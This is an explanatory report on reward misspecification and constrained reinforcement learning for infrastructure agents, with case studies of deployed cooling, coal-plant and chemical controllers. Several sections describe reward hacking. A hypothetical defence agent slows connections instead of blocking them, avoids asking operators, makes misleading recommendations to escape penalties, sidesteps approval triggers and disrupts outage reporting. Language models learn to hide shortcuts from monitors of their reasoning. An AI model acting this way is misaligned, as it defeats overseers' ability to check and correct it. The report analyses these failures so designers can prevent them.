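An agent can respect every limit its designers wrote and still do the harm they meant to prevent. The cause is misspecification, a gap between the reward or limit they wrote and what they meant. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy it produces doesn't satisfy the user's expectations. The paper attributes this partly to users' mistaken beliefs about the agent and partly to their limited ability to work out what a reward will lead to. For example, an engineer who believes that slowing a connection never breaks it sees no reason to count slowed connections as a harm.

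### Telling misspecification from other failures

Suppose the water utility's agent has a limit of two false blocks a day, but eight engineers a day complain that they can't reach the pumps. If training went badly, the agent will exceed its limit in the simulator too. If the network has changed since training, perhaps because the utility installed new sensors whose traffic looks hostile, the agent will stay within its limit in the simulator but exceed it on site. If the limit is misspecified, the agent may make exactly two false blocks a day in both places and slow the other six engineers' connections to a standstill.

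| Failure | Result by the written reward and limit | Result the designers wanted | Effect of more training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor training | Poor, even in the simulator | Poor | Usually helps |
| Changed environment | Good in the simulator, poor on site | Good in the simulator, poor on site | Helps if the data are current |
| Misspecification | Good | Poor | May make things worse |

In Chen and colleagues' simulated buildings, the failure under the fixed penalty came from poor training, since the best policy under that penalty would have kept the rooms comfortable.

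Misspecification, in the last row of the table, is the hardest problem to notice because everything the training program records looks fine. A utility can detect it only by measuring something outside the reward and the limits.

### Wrong weight, wrong measure, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call the written reward a proxy for the true one and sort its faults into three kinds, with examples from road traffic.

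| Fault | In traffic | At the water utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weight | The reward penalises acceleration too lightly, so cars emit more carbon | A false block that does 25 units of harm carries a penalty of 1 |
| Wrong measure | The reward uses average speed in place of journey time | The limit counts blocked connections in place of hours of lost service |
| Wrong scope | The city monitors speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | The limit counts false blocks only during office hours |

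The wrong weight in the table would lead the utility's agent to block all 50 alerts a day, but a wrong measure can do as much damage even when the weight is right. Bates and colleagues found this flaw in a reward that checked the network only at the end of each step, which let agents score perfectly with an intruder present in nine steps out of ten.

### An experiment with nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing a video game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. To see what happens as agents become more capable, they made the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

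In one traffic task, cars on a ramp must merge onto a busy highway, and the agent controls the acceleration of some of them. The true reward depends on average journey time, but the proxy uses average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks permanently stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake. This resembles a false block because the agent improves an average by denying access to a few people.

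| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fall came with a sudden change in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weight | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden changes phase transitions. The agent behaves acceptably until its network reaches a certain size, when it adopts a different strategy and the true reward drops sharply, which the earlier trend doesn't predict. A utility that tests a small agent and later installs a larger one therefore can't rely on the old tests. Other upgrades had a similar effect in some tasks. Letting the traffic agent set acceleration more finely lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. Giving the pandemic agent more test results also lowered the true reward slightly.

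The count of five failures in nine depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk, which many doctors would call a success. The traffic results are more convincing because hardly anyone would defend the stopped cars, but three of the five failures come from that one simulator. The table also doesn't show that wrong weights are mostly harmless. In the video game, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

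Checking that a proxy usually agrees with the true reward would not have caught most of these failures, because the two were positively correlated in almost every task, even where the agent exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could flag a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted, less capable one. Each of the three detectors they report was close to guessing on at least one task. On the merging task with the speed proxy, the two detectors that averaged the difference in actions over time rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one only 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The third, which used the range of the differences, did so 71% of the time. The test sets were small, with 10 to 23 policies each.

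### When a proxy can be gamed

Reward hacking is the name for what the larger traffic agents did, which is to score well on a proxy in a way that does badly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible at all. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

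J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the expected return under the true reward and J₂ is the expected return under the proxy.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 unit to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher on the proxy (1) than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom half the time (0.5), even though the first is worth 1 unit to the owner and the second is worth 1.5.

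Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If the agent may choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is indifferent between all policies. The argument is short for an agent that can toss a coin at the start of a run:

1. Suppose the two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is the best on both, and some policy is the worst on both.
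2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Both returns rise steadily with λ.
3. Any other policy π matches this mixture's true return at some value of λ, say 0.6, and its proxy return at some value, say 0.4.
4. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then has a lower true return than π and a higher proxy return, which contradicts the first step. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies alike.

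The result also holds for agents that choose afresh at each step, and for agents that consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a potential-based shaping bonus are among the few safe changes, since neither alters how policies rank. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, but a designer cannot be sure of having picked one.

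The theorem also applies to limits, because a cost is mathematically a reward with the sign reversed. Unless the measured cost ranks policies exactly as the real harm does, the agent can reduce the measured cost while increasing the harm. Prohibiting actions helps only because the written and intended rewards no longer need to agree about those actions.

Skalse and colleagues say that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, so it doesn't follow that every practical reward will fail. A single pair of misranked policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever find them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a useful definition should also separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

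The performance of a utility's existing controller is an obvious choice for that level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee close to this. Under certain conditions, the repaired and true rewards don't rank a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward in opposite orders. The guarantee doesn't cover the other policies the agent passes through during training, but a utility cares most about whether the new agent is worse than the old controller.

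### Ways around a limit

**Slowing instead of blocking.** Suppose the utility limits its agent to two false blocks a day and otherwise rewards it only for preventing attacks. The agent can slow every suspicious connection until nothing gets through. Attack loss and the count of false blocks are then both zero, but about 46 legitimate users a day are stuck. On the utility's written measures, this policy scores better than even the counting policy described earlier. The Lagrange multiplier would also fall to zero, which normally means that the limit is easy to meet, but designers should be suspicious if the drop is sudden.

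The limit should apply to lost service, however the agent causes it. If a block lasts three hours, a limit of two blocks a day allows six connection-hours of lost service. Slowing 46 connections to a standstill for three hours each would cause 138. The utility still has to decide when a slow connection counts as lost. A pressure sensor that sends a few bytes a minute works at 1% of normal speed, but an engineer's remote session doesn't. Whatever threshold the utility chooses, the agent gains by slowing connections almost to that point, so each important service needs its own test, such as whether the pressure reading arrived on time.

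Suppose the agent loses 30 units of reward for each false block that someone reports. Staff report 90% of their own outages, so blocking a legitimate staff connection carries an expected penalty of 27. That is enough to protect staff connections that have a 20% chance of being hostile. Automatic sensors can't report outages, and engineers notice only 5% of sensor outages. Blocking a legitimate sensor connection therefore carries an expected penalty of 1.5, so the agent blocks sensors even when there is a 2% chance that the connection is hostile. The agent gains further if it disrupts the phone system that people use to report outages.

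A published measure has a similar gap. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, measure how much an attack reduces a network's resilience:

ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ Nⱼ × cost(i, j)

Here wᵢ is the weight of an operational goal, such as keeping services available or data confidential, and Nⱼ is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupts service j. The formula lets operators give a login server more weight than a laptop, which addresses one of Bates and colleagues' complaints about CAGE 2. But Nⱼ counts only disruption by the attacker, so a defence agent that took every server offline itself would score perfectly. Their simulator does penalise the agent for restoring machines, so the flaw is more in the measure than in the training. Counting every step in which a service is down, whatever the cause, would fix it.

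For the utility, the equivalent fix is to send test traffic over every connection or have engineers audit a random sample of blocks. Audits are slow. If the agent makes two false blocks a day and engineers check 5% of all blocks, they find one false block every ten days on average. Test traffic is faster, but an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary traffic may learn not to block it.

**Avoiding the operator.** An agent penalized for each question it asks gains by not asking. In the earlier figures, an operator's answer is worth at most 20 units, so with a penalty of 25 units per question the agent never asks. Managers could easily mistake the lack of questions for a sign that the agent is competent.

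Cancelling the penalty for a question whenever the operator changes the agent's decision gives the agent a reason to mislead. The rule is meant to avoid penalizing useful questions, but the agent can escape the penalty every time by recommending the opposite of what it believes. A tired operator who approves the recommendation would then carry out the wrong action. A cap on the number of questions avoids this problem because the agent gains nothing from a misleading recommendation and does best to save its questions for the alerts where they help most.

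An agent can evade mandatory triggers in a different way. If isolating the control segment requires an operator's approval, the agent can instead block every connection to the segment one at a time, since no single block needs approval. The utility should define the trigger by its effect, so that the agent needs approval for any action that would leave staff unable to reach the pumps. This definition requires a separate component to work out which machines can still reach each other, and it doesn't stop an agent that leaves one barely usable connection open.

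**Using up the limit.** The evasions above come from the agent's own training, but an attacker can also use up a limit on blocking with decoys. This is easier if the limit counts all blocks, because any decoy will do. If it counts only false blocks, the attacker must make legitimate users look hostile, for instance by forging traffic from a contractor's address. That does more harm, because each decoy also cuts off a real person.

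| Rule for the agent | Effect of a flood of decoy alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Two false blocks a day | The agent can't respond to weaker alerts for the rest of the day |
| False blocks on up to 4% of alerts | 1,000 alerts permit 40 false blocks |
| A separate allowance for each group of users | The attacker exhausts only the groups it can imitate |
| No limit on alerts with a 90% chance of attack | The attacker has to forge stronger evidence |

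With 50 alerts a day, the first two rules permit the same number of false blocks. Under attack, however, the fixed limit lets an attacker stop the agent from blocking, while the proportional limit lets an attacker make it block the utility's own staff. Separate allowances limit the damage, but the agent cannot block the real attack if it comes through the group whose allowance has run out.

A fixed limit with an exception for strong evidence seems the better choice for a utility, as long as the system alerts a person when the allowance runs out early. If an allowance that normally lasts all day is gone by nine in the morning, that is itself evidence of an attack. But an attacker who uses up the allowance every morning for a month will teach the operators to ignore the warning.

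Designers can look for such weaknesses by training the defender against attackers that adapt. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulators in which the attacker switches strategy and, where feasible, learns alongside the defender. An attacker trained this way could learn to exhaust the limit with decoys, but only if the simulator lets it create them.

### Training that hid shortcuts without reducing them

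Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

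Over the same period, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably increased. If those features track shortcuts accurately, the number of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall in mentions, although it comes from one pair of runs. The reasoning was still useful at the end because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

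A model's written reasoning can also become misleading even when training does not target mentions of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced earlier experiments with openly available models and found reward hacking across a range of models and settings. When the researchers added a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the model still learned to take shortcuts, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

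Most infrastructure agents produce no written reasoning. A chiller agent or a defence agent trained with PPO turns measurements into actions, so the Google result can't apply to it directly. The result is more relevant to agents built on language models, such as the one in Bandara and colleagues' design.

A signal that people use to monitor an agent becomes less reliable once training penalises the agent for it. At the utility, such signals include questions to operators, reported confidence, interventions by a shield and entries in the log of blocks. Penalising any of them may reduce the underlying problem, or it may only reduce the signal, as in Langlois and Everitt's test of a supervised agent. The utility should therefore keep at least one measure of harm, such as random audit results, out of training.

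### Advice from people who build training environments

In their April 2026 guidance on defence agents, Hicks and colleagues recommend that, before writing a reward, a team specify the network, its users' needs, the assets to protect and how it will recognise success. The team should then justify each part of the reward in writing against that specification, and check whether the reward treats very different events as equal, such as restoring an office computer and restoring an operational server.

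They also advise against detailed rewards. Each extra term determines, often unintentionally, how much of one harm the agent will accept to avoid another, and gives the agent another number to exploit. They prefer a sparse reward for a few states that clearly match the goal. This is practical in network defence because each run can begin with a clean network, so the agent receives some reward from the start. If a large network makes learning too hard, the team can train on a small one first and then enlarge it.

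They want evaluators to measure what happens in the simulated network, because average reward shows only how well the agent has optimised the reward. Evaluators should record which machines the attacker reaches, by what kind of attack, and where and how the defender acts. They should also repeat training from several random starting points, since a single good run may be luck. At the utility, a table of actions by type would show that the agent slows everyone to a standstill, even though its false-block count is zero.

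The guidance is based on a single workshop, held in November 2025, and reports no new experiments. It covers a single agent defending a network, not agents that run pumps or grids. Its preference for sparse rewards rests mainly on two studies by an overlapping group of researchers, the one by Bates and colleagues described earlier and *Less is more?* (Bates, 2025). *Less is more?* also found that sparse rewards gave more effective agents and more stable training, but its figures are less one-sided, since the detailed reward in MiniCAGE protected the operational server far better.

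The bigger problem for proportionality is that a reward of 1 whenever no machine is compromised leaves out legitimate users. Hicks and colleagues include meeting users' demands in the goal, so by their own account this reward has the wrong scope. The utility could instead give a reward of 1 only when no machine is compromised and every essential service is responding. That reward is still sparse, and an agent can't earn it by rebooting the pump controllers at every step. But the agent would lose as much reward for one failed sensor as for a complete shutdown, and it might never be rewarded on a network where something is always out of order. The guidance has no equivalent advice for writing limits, which would be the natural place to set different tolerances for a failed sensor and a stopped pump.

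## Results from plants, buildings and grids in operation

Most results so far come from simulators, where mistakes harm nobody, but a few agents have also run working equipment. Here, an agent counts as deployed if its output changes what equipment does at a site that people depend on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* sets a stricter standard for evidence of deployment, under which a published account should cover what the agent controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards and fallbacks it had, and how its effects were measured. Few cases meet that standard, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data.

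The table grades the main cases. A live trial runs for a set period and compares the agent with the old controller or with conditions before the trial. In lasting operation, the agent has become the ordinary controller. An operator's claim is a company's report that outsiders can't check.

| System | What it controls | Time in operation | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chiller agent, two sites | Cooling plant settings | About three months per site, on alternate days | Live trial |
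| Data-centre agent, China | Fans and valves in two server rooms | Over 2,000 hours during 2024 | Live trial |
| DeepThermal, four Chinese coal plants | Nothing directly, since it advises operators | Tests of one to two hours | Live trial, with continuing use claimed by the developers |
| Yokogawa's controller, Japan | A distillation column | Almost a year before formal adoption | Lasting operation, according to the companies |
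| Gas turbine tuner, Dubai | Turbine tuning | Unknown | Operator's claim, reported second-hand |

### Cooling trials at two sites

Luo and colleagues ran the best-documented trial, testing their chiller agent at two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other served a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's choices wouldn't affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

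Alternating the controllers by day is a strong design because both operated with much the same weather and users. Engineers had also tuned Trane's controller while preparing the sites, so the agent was compared with a better baseline than it would be in most buildings. But the savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand, when the machines have spare capacity, and the tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, so savings might be smaller over a full summer. Alternating days also can't show whether one controller causes more slow damage, such as wear, because both used the same machines.

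The managers would tolerate small violations of their limits on sensor readings, which would seem to suit a penalty. However, the team found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". It couldn't guarantee a strict limit either, because future readings depend partly on the weather. The agent therefore filters its 100,000 or so candidate actions, keeping an action a only if, for every limited reading,

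μ(a) + ασ(a) ≤ u

Here μ is the average prediction of ten neural networks, σ is how much they disagree, u is the limit, and α was set to 1. For readings with a minimum, the test is reversed. The agent can go closer to the limit with actions on which the networks agree more. If the limit on a water temperature is 45°F, for example, it discards an action with a prediction of 44.6°F and a disagreement of 0.5, but keeps one with a prediction of 44.8°F and a disagreement of 0.1.

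The filter's reliability depends on the networks' predictions, and early versions of the networks didn't take the actions into account. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so some settings varied little in its records, and the networks could predict well from the state of the plant alone. They therefore gave every candidate action the same prediction, so the filter couldn't separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

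The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling engineers expected. Ordinary accuracy scores hadn't revealed it. The team then chose the inputs for each prediction by hand and trained only on data collected while the agent was in control, although Trane's controller had produced about ten times as much data.

### Limits that people had to rewrite

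The agent had 24 limits on sensor readings and 59 on its actions. Managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they had never needed to write down every limit in advance. One limit tied a water temperature to six other measurements and settings through nested minimums and maximums.

Some combinations of limits left the agent with no permitted action. In other cases, Trane's controller took actions that the agent's limits forbade. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax the limits in both cases, which seems reasonable, since the written limits were stricter than the practice they were supposed to describe. But comparing the agent with Trane's controller mainly reveals limits that are too tight. Engineers may discover a missing limit only when the agent does something that alarms them.

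The paper charts violations for only one of the two sites. There, the agent kept sensor readings within its limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Both controllers broke some limits that the team later judged too tight.

The agent could take control only after an operator flipped a switch that let the plant accept its recommendations. Control returned automatically to the old controller if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or had no permitted action left. The research team and Trane could also switch the agent off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists how often an agent hands back control among the safety metrics that deployed systems track, but Luo and colleagues don't report that rate.

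One of the agent's energy-saving strategies shows how much a limit depends on its sensor. The 45°F limit applied to the reading from a sensor on the main supply pipe. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher, so the agent learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a correction for poor calibration, which is right if the main sensor was accurate. If it read 2°F too low, the true temperature was 47°F, and the agent had learned to exceed the limit while the main sensor showed 45°F.

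### Whether Google's data centres count

The chiller agent grew out of an earlier controller for Google's own data centres, which would be a much larger deployment than two buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes that controller as reinforcement learning that chooses actions much as the chiller agent does, but from the readings of thousands of sensors.

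*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because the controller might be a form of predictive control. A predictive controller uses a model of the plant to plan a short way ahead, and replans at every step. There is some basis for the doubt, since Google also published a predictive controller for data-centre cooling in 2018. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses that controller as a baseline.

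But Luo and colleagues, whose team included Google staff, say that their algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. Their agent predicts only the next 15 minutes and picks the best action, so it is close to predictive control. It differs mainly in learning its predictions from the results of its own actions, some of which it takes to explore. If the two trial sites count as reinforcement learning, the data centres probably should too. For judging safety, the label matters less than the fact that Su and colleagues report neither a duration nor a count of violations.

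### A year of tests in a Chinese data centre

According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a policy learned online could breach service requirements or let equipment overheat. Meta therefore trains its cooling agent in a simulator. Zhan and colleagues consider simulators costly to build and too unlike the real site, so they trained their agent entirely on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. Every five minutes, the agent sets the fan speed and valve opening of the air-cooling units.

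The temperature limits enter as penalties in the reward:

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σ ln(1 + e^(T − 25)) − β₃Σo − β₄Σ ln(1 + e^(L − ρ))

Here f is a fan's speed, o is a valve's opening, T is the air temperature in °C at a sensor in front of the servers, and L is the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit, which should stay below ρ. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive. Before weighting, the penalty for one sensor is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at the limit of 25°C, and 2.13 at 27°C. The small penalty below the limit encourages the agent to keep a margin, but no rule stops it from going over.

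The chiller team couldn't get penalty values from its experts. Zhan and colleagues instead set each weight so that all the terms had a similar average size in the records. They tested this choice on a rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Multiplying the temperature weight by five or ten had little effect on energy use, and the temperature stayed under its limit in every six-hour run.

One possible reason is that training also penalises the agent for departing from the recorded actions, so the old controllers' caution would carry over whatever the weights. If so, the result is weak evidence about agents that are free to try very different actions. Two other learning methods used less energy than some of their rivals on the rig but let it overheat. One of them was designed to learn by interacting with a simulator but had only records to learn from, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

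At the data centre, the operator first let the agent run 4 cooling units in each room, then 6, then all 10 or 11. During the early stages, the existing controllers ran the other units, which limited the damage a bad policy could have done. This is a sensible way to apply proportionality to a rollout, whatever the agent's reward contains.

Under the agent's control, the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' fell by 14% to 21%. In one room, the units' average power fell from about 37 kW to 30 kW, while the servers used about 600 kW. The 21% figure compares a day in November with a day in May, so the season may have contributed. In a better comparison, the agent controlled four units for 14 days and the old controllers ran them for the next 14. The agent's cooling was more efficient at every level of server load.

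Zhan and colleagues report no violations of the 25°C limit in more than 2,000 hours. The old controllers also stayed below it during their 14 days, so the limit wasn't especially hard to meet. The record is also too short to rule out a fairly high rate of failure. If violations happened independently and at a steady rate, 2,000 hours without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 670 hours, or about 13 a year.

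The agent's commands go straight to the cooling units. The paper doesn't describe an operator override, though staff could presumably return the units to their old controllers. The system averages the agent's last five outputs to avoid jerky control, so a sudden change in the agent's choice takes 20 minutes to have its full effect. This delay could matter if a cooling unit failed.

Live tests like these are valuable because choosing a policy from records alone is risky. In a simulated pricing problem, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* used past data to rank six policies and compared the results with the true ranking. With data from a single randomised policy, one standard method's rankings had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking, no better than guessing. With data from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. Records from a plant that has always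 run under one controller are of the less useful, single-policy kind.

### Advice to operators at coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent installed in four large Chinese coal plants. It recommends settings for valves, fans and other equipment, and an operator decides whether to apply them. The screen shows each recommended setting directly beneath the current one, and marks the recommendation in yellow or red if the two values differ greatly.

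This lets the operator override the agent completely, but nobody can closely examine its recommendations for 70 to 100 control variables every 20 or 30 seconds. The colours also show disagreement with the agent rather than danger, so an operator who treats red as a warning will tend to follow the advice.

The agent learned from one to two years of plant records and a simulator built from them. Because Zhan and colleagues didn't fully trust the simulator, they discarded simulated steps where a little noise in the inputs changed the prediction a lot, and reduced the reward for steps unlike anything in the records.

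DeepThermal is also a rare case of a constrained Markov decision process in a working plant. It adds up violations of the limits on load, pressure and temperature, using weights set by experts, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the expected total below a single ceiling. The agent can therefore use the whole allowance on pressure violations if it stays within the load and temperature limits. A separate ceiling for each type of violation would prevent this.

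The published results come from six tests at two of the plants. Within about an hour, combustion efficiency rose by a maximum of between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points, depending on the test. The starting efficiency, published for only two of the tests, was around 93%. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a lasting gain of half a percentage point would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

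These tests are much weaker evidence than the cooling trials. Each compares the best value after the operator began following the advice with the value at the start, so ordinary fluctuation alone would produce some gain. The operators knew they were in a test, and there was no matching period without the advice. Zhan and colleagues say that all four plants operated safely, but give no count of violations.

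### Company accounts of other systems

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has the longest record of direct control. Yokogawa (2022) announced that its agent had controlled part of a chemical plant by itself for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the agent had run a distillation column for almost a year and that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, would formally adopt it. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says the agent is still running a process that had been difficult to automate.

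*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes a continuous process that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Changes in temperature, raw material or heat can affect both the product and the energy used.

ENEOS's decision to keep the agent is meaningful evidence of product quality, because a controller that often spoiled the product would cost the company money. It is weaker evidence of safety margins, because a column can make good butadiene for a year while coming close to a pressure limit several times, and a count of days in operation wouldn't reveal this. All these accounts come from companies with an interest in the agent's success or from an article that one of them paid for.

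Su and colleagues also list a gas turbine tuner that the Dubai electricity and water authority, DEWA, developed with Siemens Energy in 2019. It combines reinforcement learning with a detailed simulation of the turbine and now runs on four turbines. The review says that upgrades to the turbines will make it possible to reduce outages by about 25%. It doesn't say how the tuner enforces its limits, whether it has broken any, or who can override it.

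In Canada, the telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research centre, cut annual electricity use by nearly 12% in pilot tests at small data centres. A system called SAB reportedly cut spending on heating, ventilation and air conditioning by 54% in a large commercial building in northern Europe.

The 54% figure needs more support than the others because the building already used little energy, which Su and colleagues say made further savings particularly hard. Lower energy prices can also reduce spending. Across all industries, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that agents tested against live controls typically improve results by a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while simulations and tests on past data show gains from tens of percent to more than 100%. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms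 have advanced faster than the evidence from deployed cooling agents.

### Power grids

Agents have made less progress on power grids. Grid operators must keep the voltage close to its intended level, and researchers have trained many agents to do this in simulation. Su and colleagues consider the task suitable for reinforcement learning with safety limits, but they list no real deployments of it. They explain that tests on real equipment are rare and mostly done in buildings, where a mistake affects fewer people. The grid competitions and the shielded planner described earlier also ran only in simulation.

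Su and colleagues advise against using reinforcement learning for some grid tasks. Protective relays must isolate a fault within milliseconds, and no training run can cover every possible fault. For the central dispatch of power stations, they prefer conventional optimisation because a learned policy may occasionally break a limit. They also see little benefit where engineers already have an accurate model, and too much risk where data are scarce, as in extreme weather.

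Real grids also have a delay between measurement and action, so a fast disturbance may have changed by the time a command arrives. Commands can get lost, and worn equipment may not carry them out accurately. Su and colleagues suggest that agents prepare commands in advance for the states they predict, and that equipment confirm every command it receives.

The way researchers measure voltage violations would also need care on a real grid. One simulated study in the review uses

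cost = Σ max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0)

where v is the voltage at one point of the grid as a fraction of its intended level. The cost is zero while every point stays within 5%. Beyond that, ten neighbourhoods that are each one percentage point outside the band count the same as one neighbourhood that is ten points outside it. The second case is much more likely to damage people's appliances. A separate limit for each neighbourhood would distinguish the two.

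### Unpublished failures and uncounted harm

Nearly all the detailed accounts above come from people who built, sold or bought the agent, and nearly all report success. Companies have little reason to publish a trial they stopped after a week. Suppose 20 plants each try an agent, 12 of them save 10% of their energy, and 8 use 5% more. The true average saving is 4%, but if only the successful results are published, the published average will be 10%. This bias could be worse in safety records, since a company whose plant has an accident may also have legal reasons not to disclose it.

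Su and colleagues don't separate agents with special safety methods from the others in their list, because they assume that any agent used in practice must already stay within its limits. The chiller agent is a counterexample, since it broke some of its limits and its operators accepted this. Luo and colleagues are unusually open about such problems. Their account of conflicting limits and networks that failed to take actions into account is probably more useful to another team than the energy savings they report.

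The limits in these cases are also easier to write than a limit on false blocks, because no sensor detects whether a disconnected user was legitimate. These limits mostly concern temperatures, pressures and flows, which sensors measure every few minutes and for which engineers generally know the dangerous levels.

Luo and colleagues infer that occupants at the two cooling sites stayed comfortable from the fact that the agent stayed within the managers' limits on the plant's sensor readings. They don't report asking the occupants. The mixed-use building contained a clinic, whose patients may tolerate heat less well than shoppers do, but the published results don't separate the two groups.

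The harm to third parties is clearer in DeepThermal, because burning coal produces nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air that people nearby breathe. The agent's reward gives a weight of 0.8 to efficiency and 0.2 to reducing these emissions, so the agent may accept more pollution if efficiency rises enough. Zhan and colleagues chose these weights because efficiency is the main concern of many power plants, though people living nearby might have chosen differently. In the tests, emissions stayed roughly level or fell slightly, but they were measured before the exhaust was cleaned, so the results don't show how much pollution reached the neighbours.

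### Automated blocking on live networks

None of these agents decides whom to disconnect. CSET found no operational use of autonomous cyber defence in 2023. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists no defence agent among its confirmed deployments either, though it was written for economists and didn't set out to find one. A company or an army could be running such an agent in secret, but there is no public evidence about how one behaves on live infrastructure.

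Conventional security software already blocks suspected threats automatically, and its mistakes give some idea of the possible harm. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program identified an essential Windows XP file as a virus and quarantined it. Computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed surgeries. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software caused harm by crashing computers rather than by mistakenly blocking a file. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

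In both cases, one error reached many organisations at once because they all ran the same software, and staff had to repair many machines by hand. A defence agent sold to hundreds of utilities could fail in the same way. If a fault made every copy isolate its control segment at the same time, a limit of two false blocks a day at each utility would do little to contain it. Releasing each new version to a few sites first would help more, much as the Chinese data centre started with four cooling units.

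The method of the cooling trials wouldn't transfer well to a defence agent. A chiller plant uses energy every hour, so three months of alternating days produce plenty of data. If a serious attack comes once in ten years, a three-month trial has about a 2.5% chance of including one. False blocks are much easier to measure, because an agent that makes two a day would make about 180 in three months. A utility could count them without cutting anyone off by running the agent in shadow mode and having staff check each connection it would have blocked. Staff could also stage attacks during the trial, but the results would cover only the kinds of attack they had thought of.
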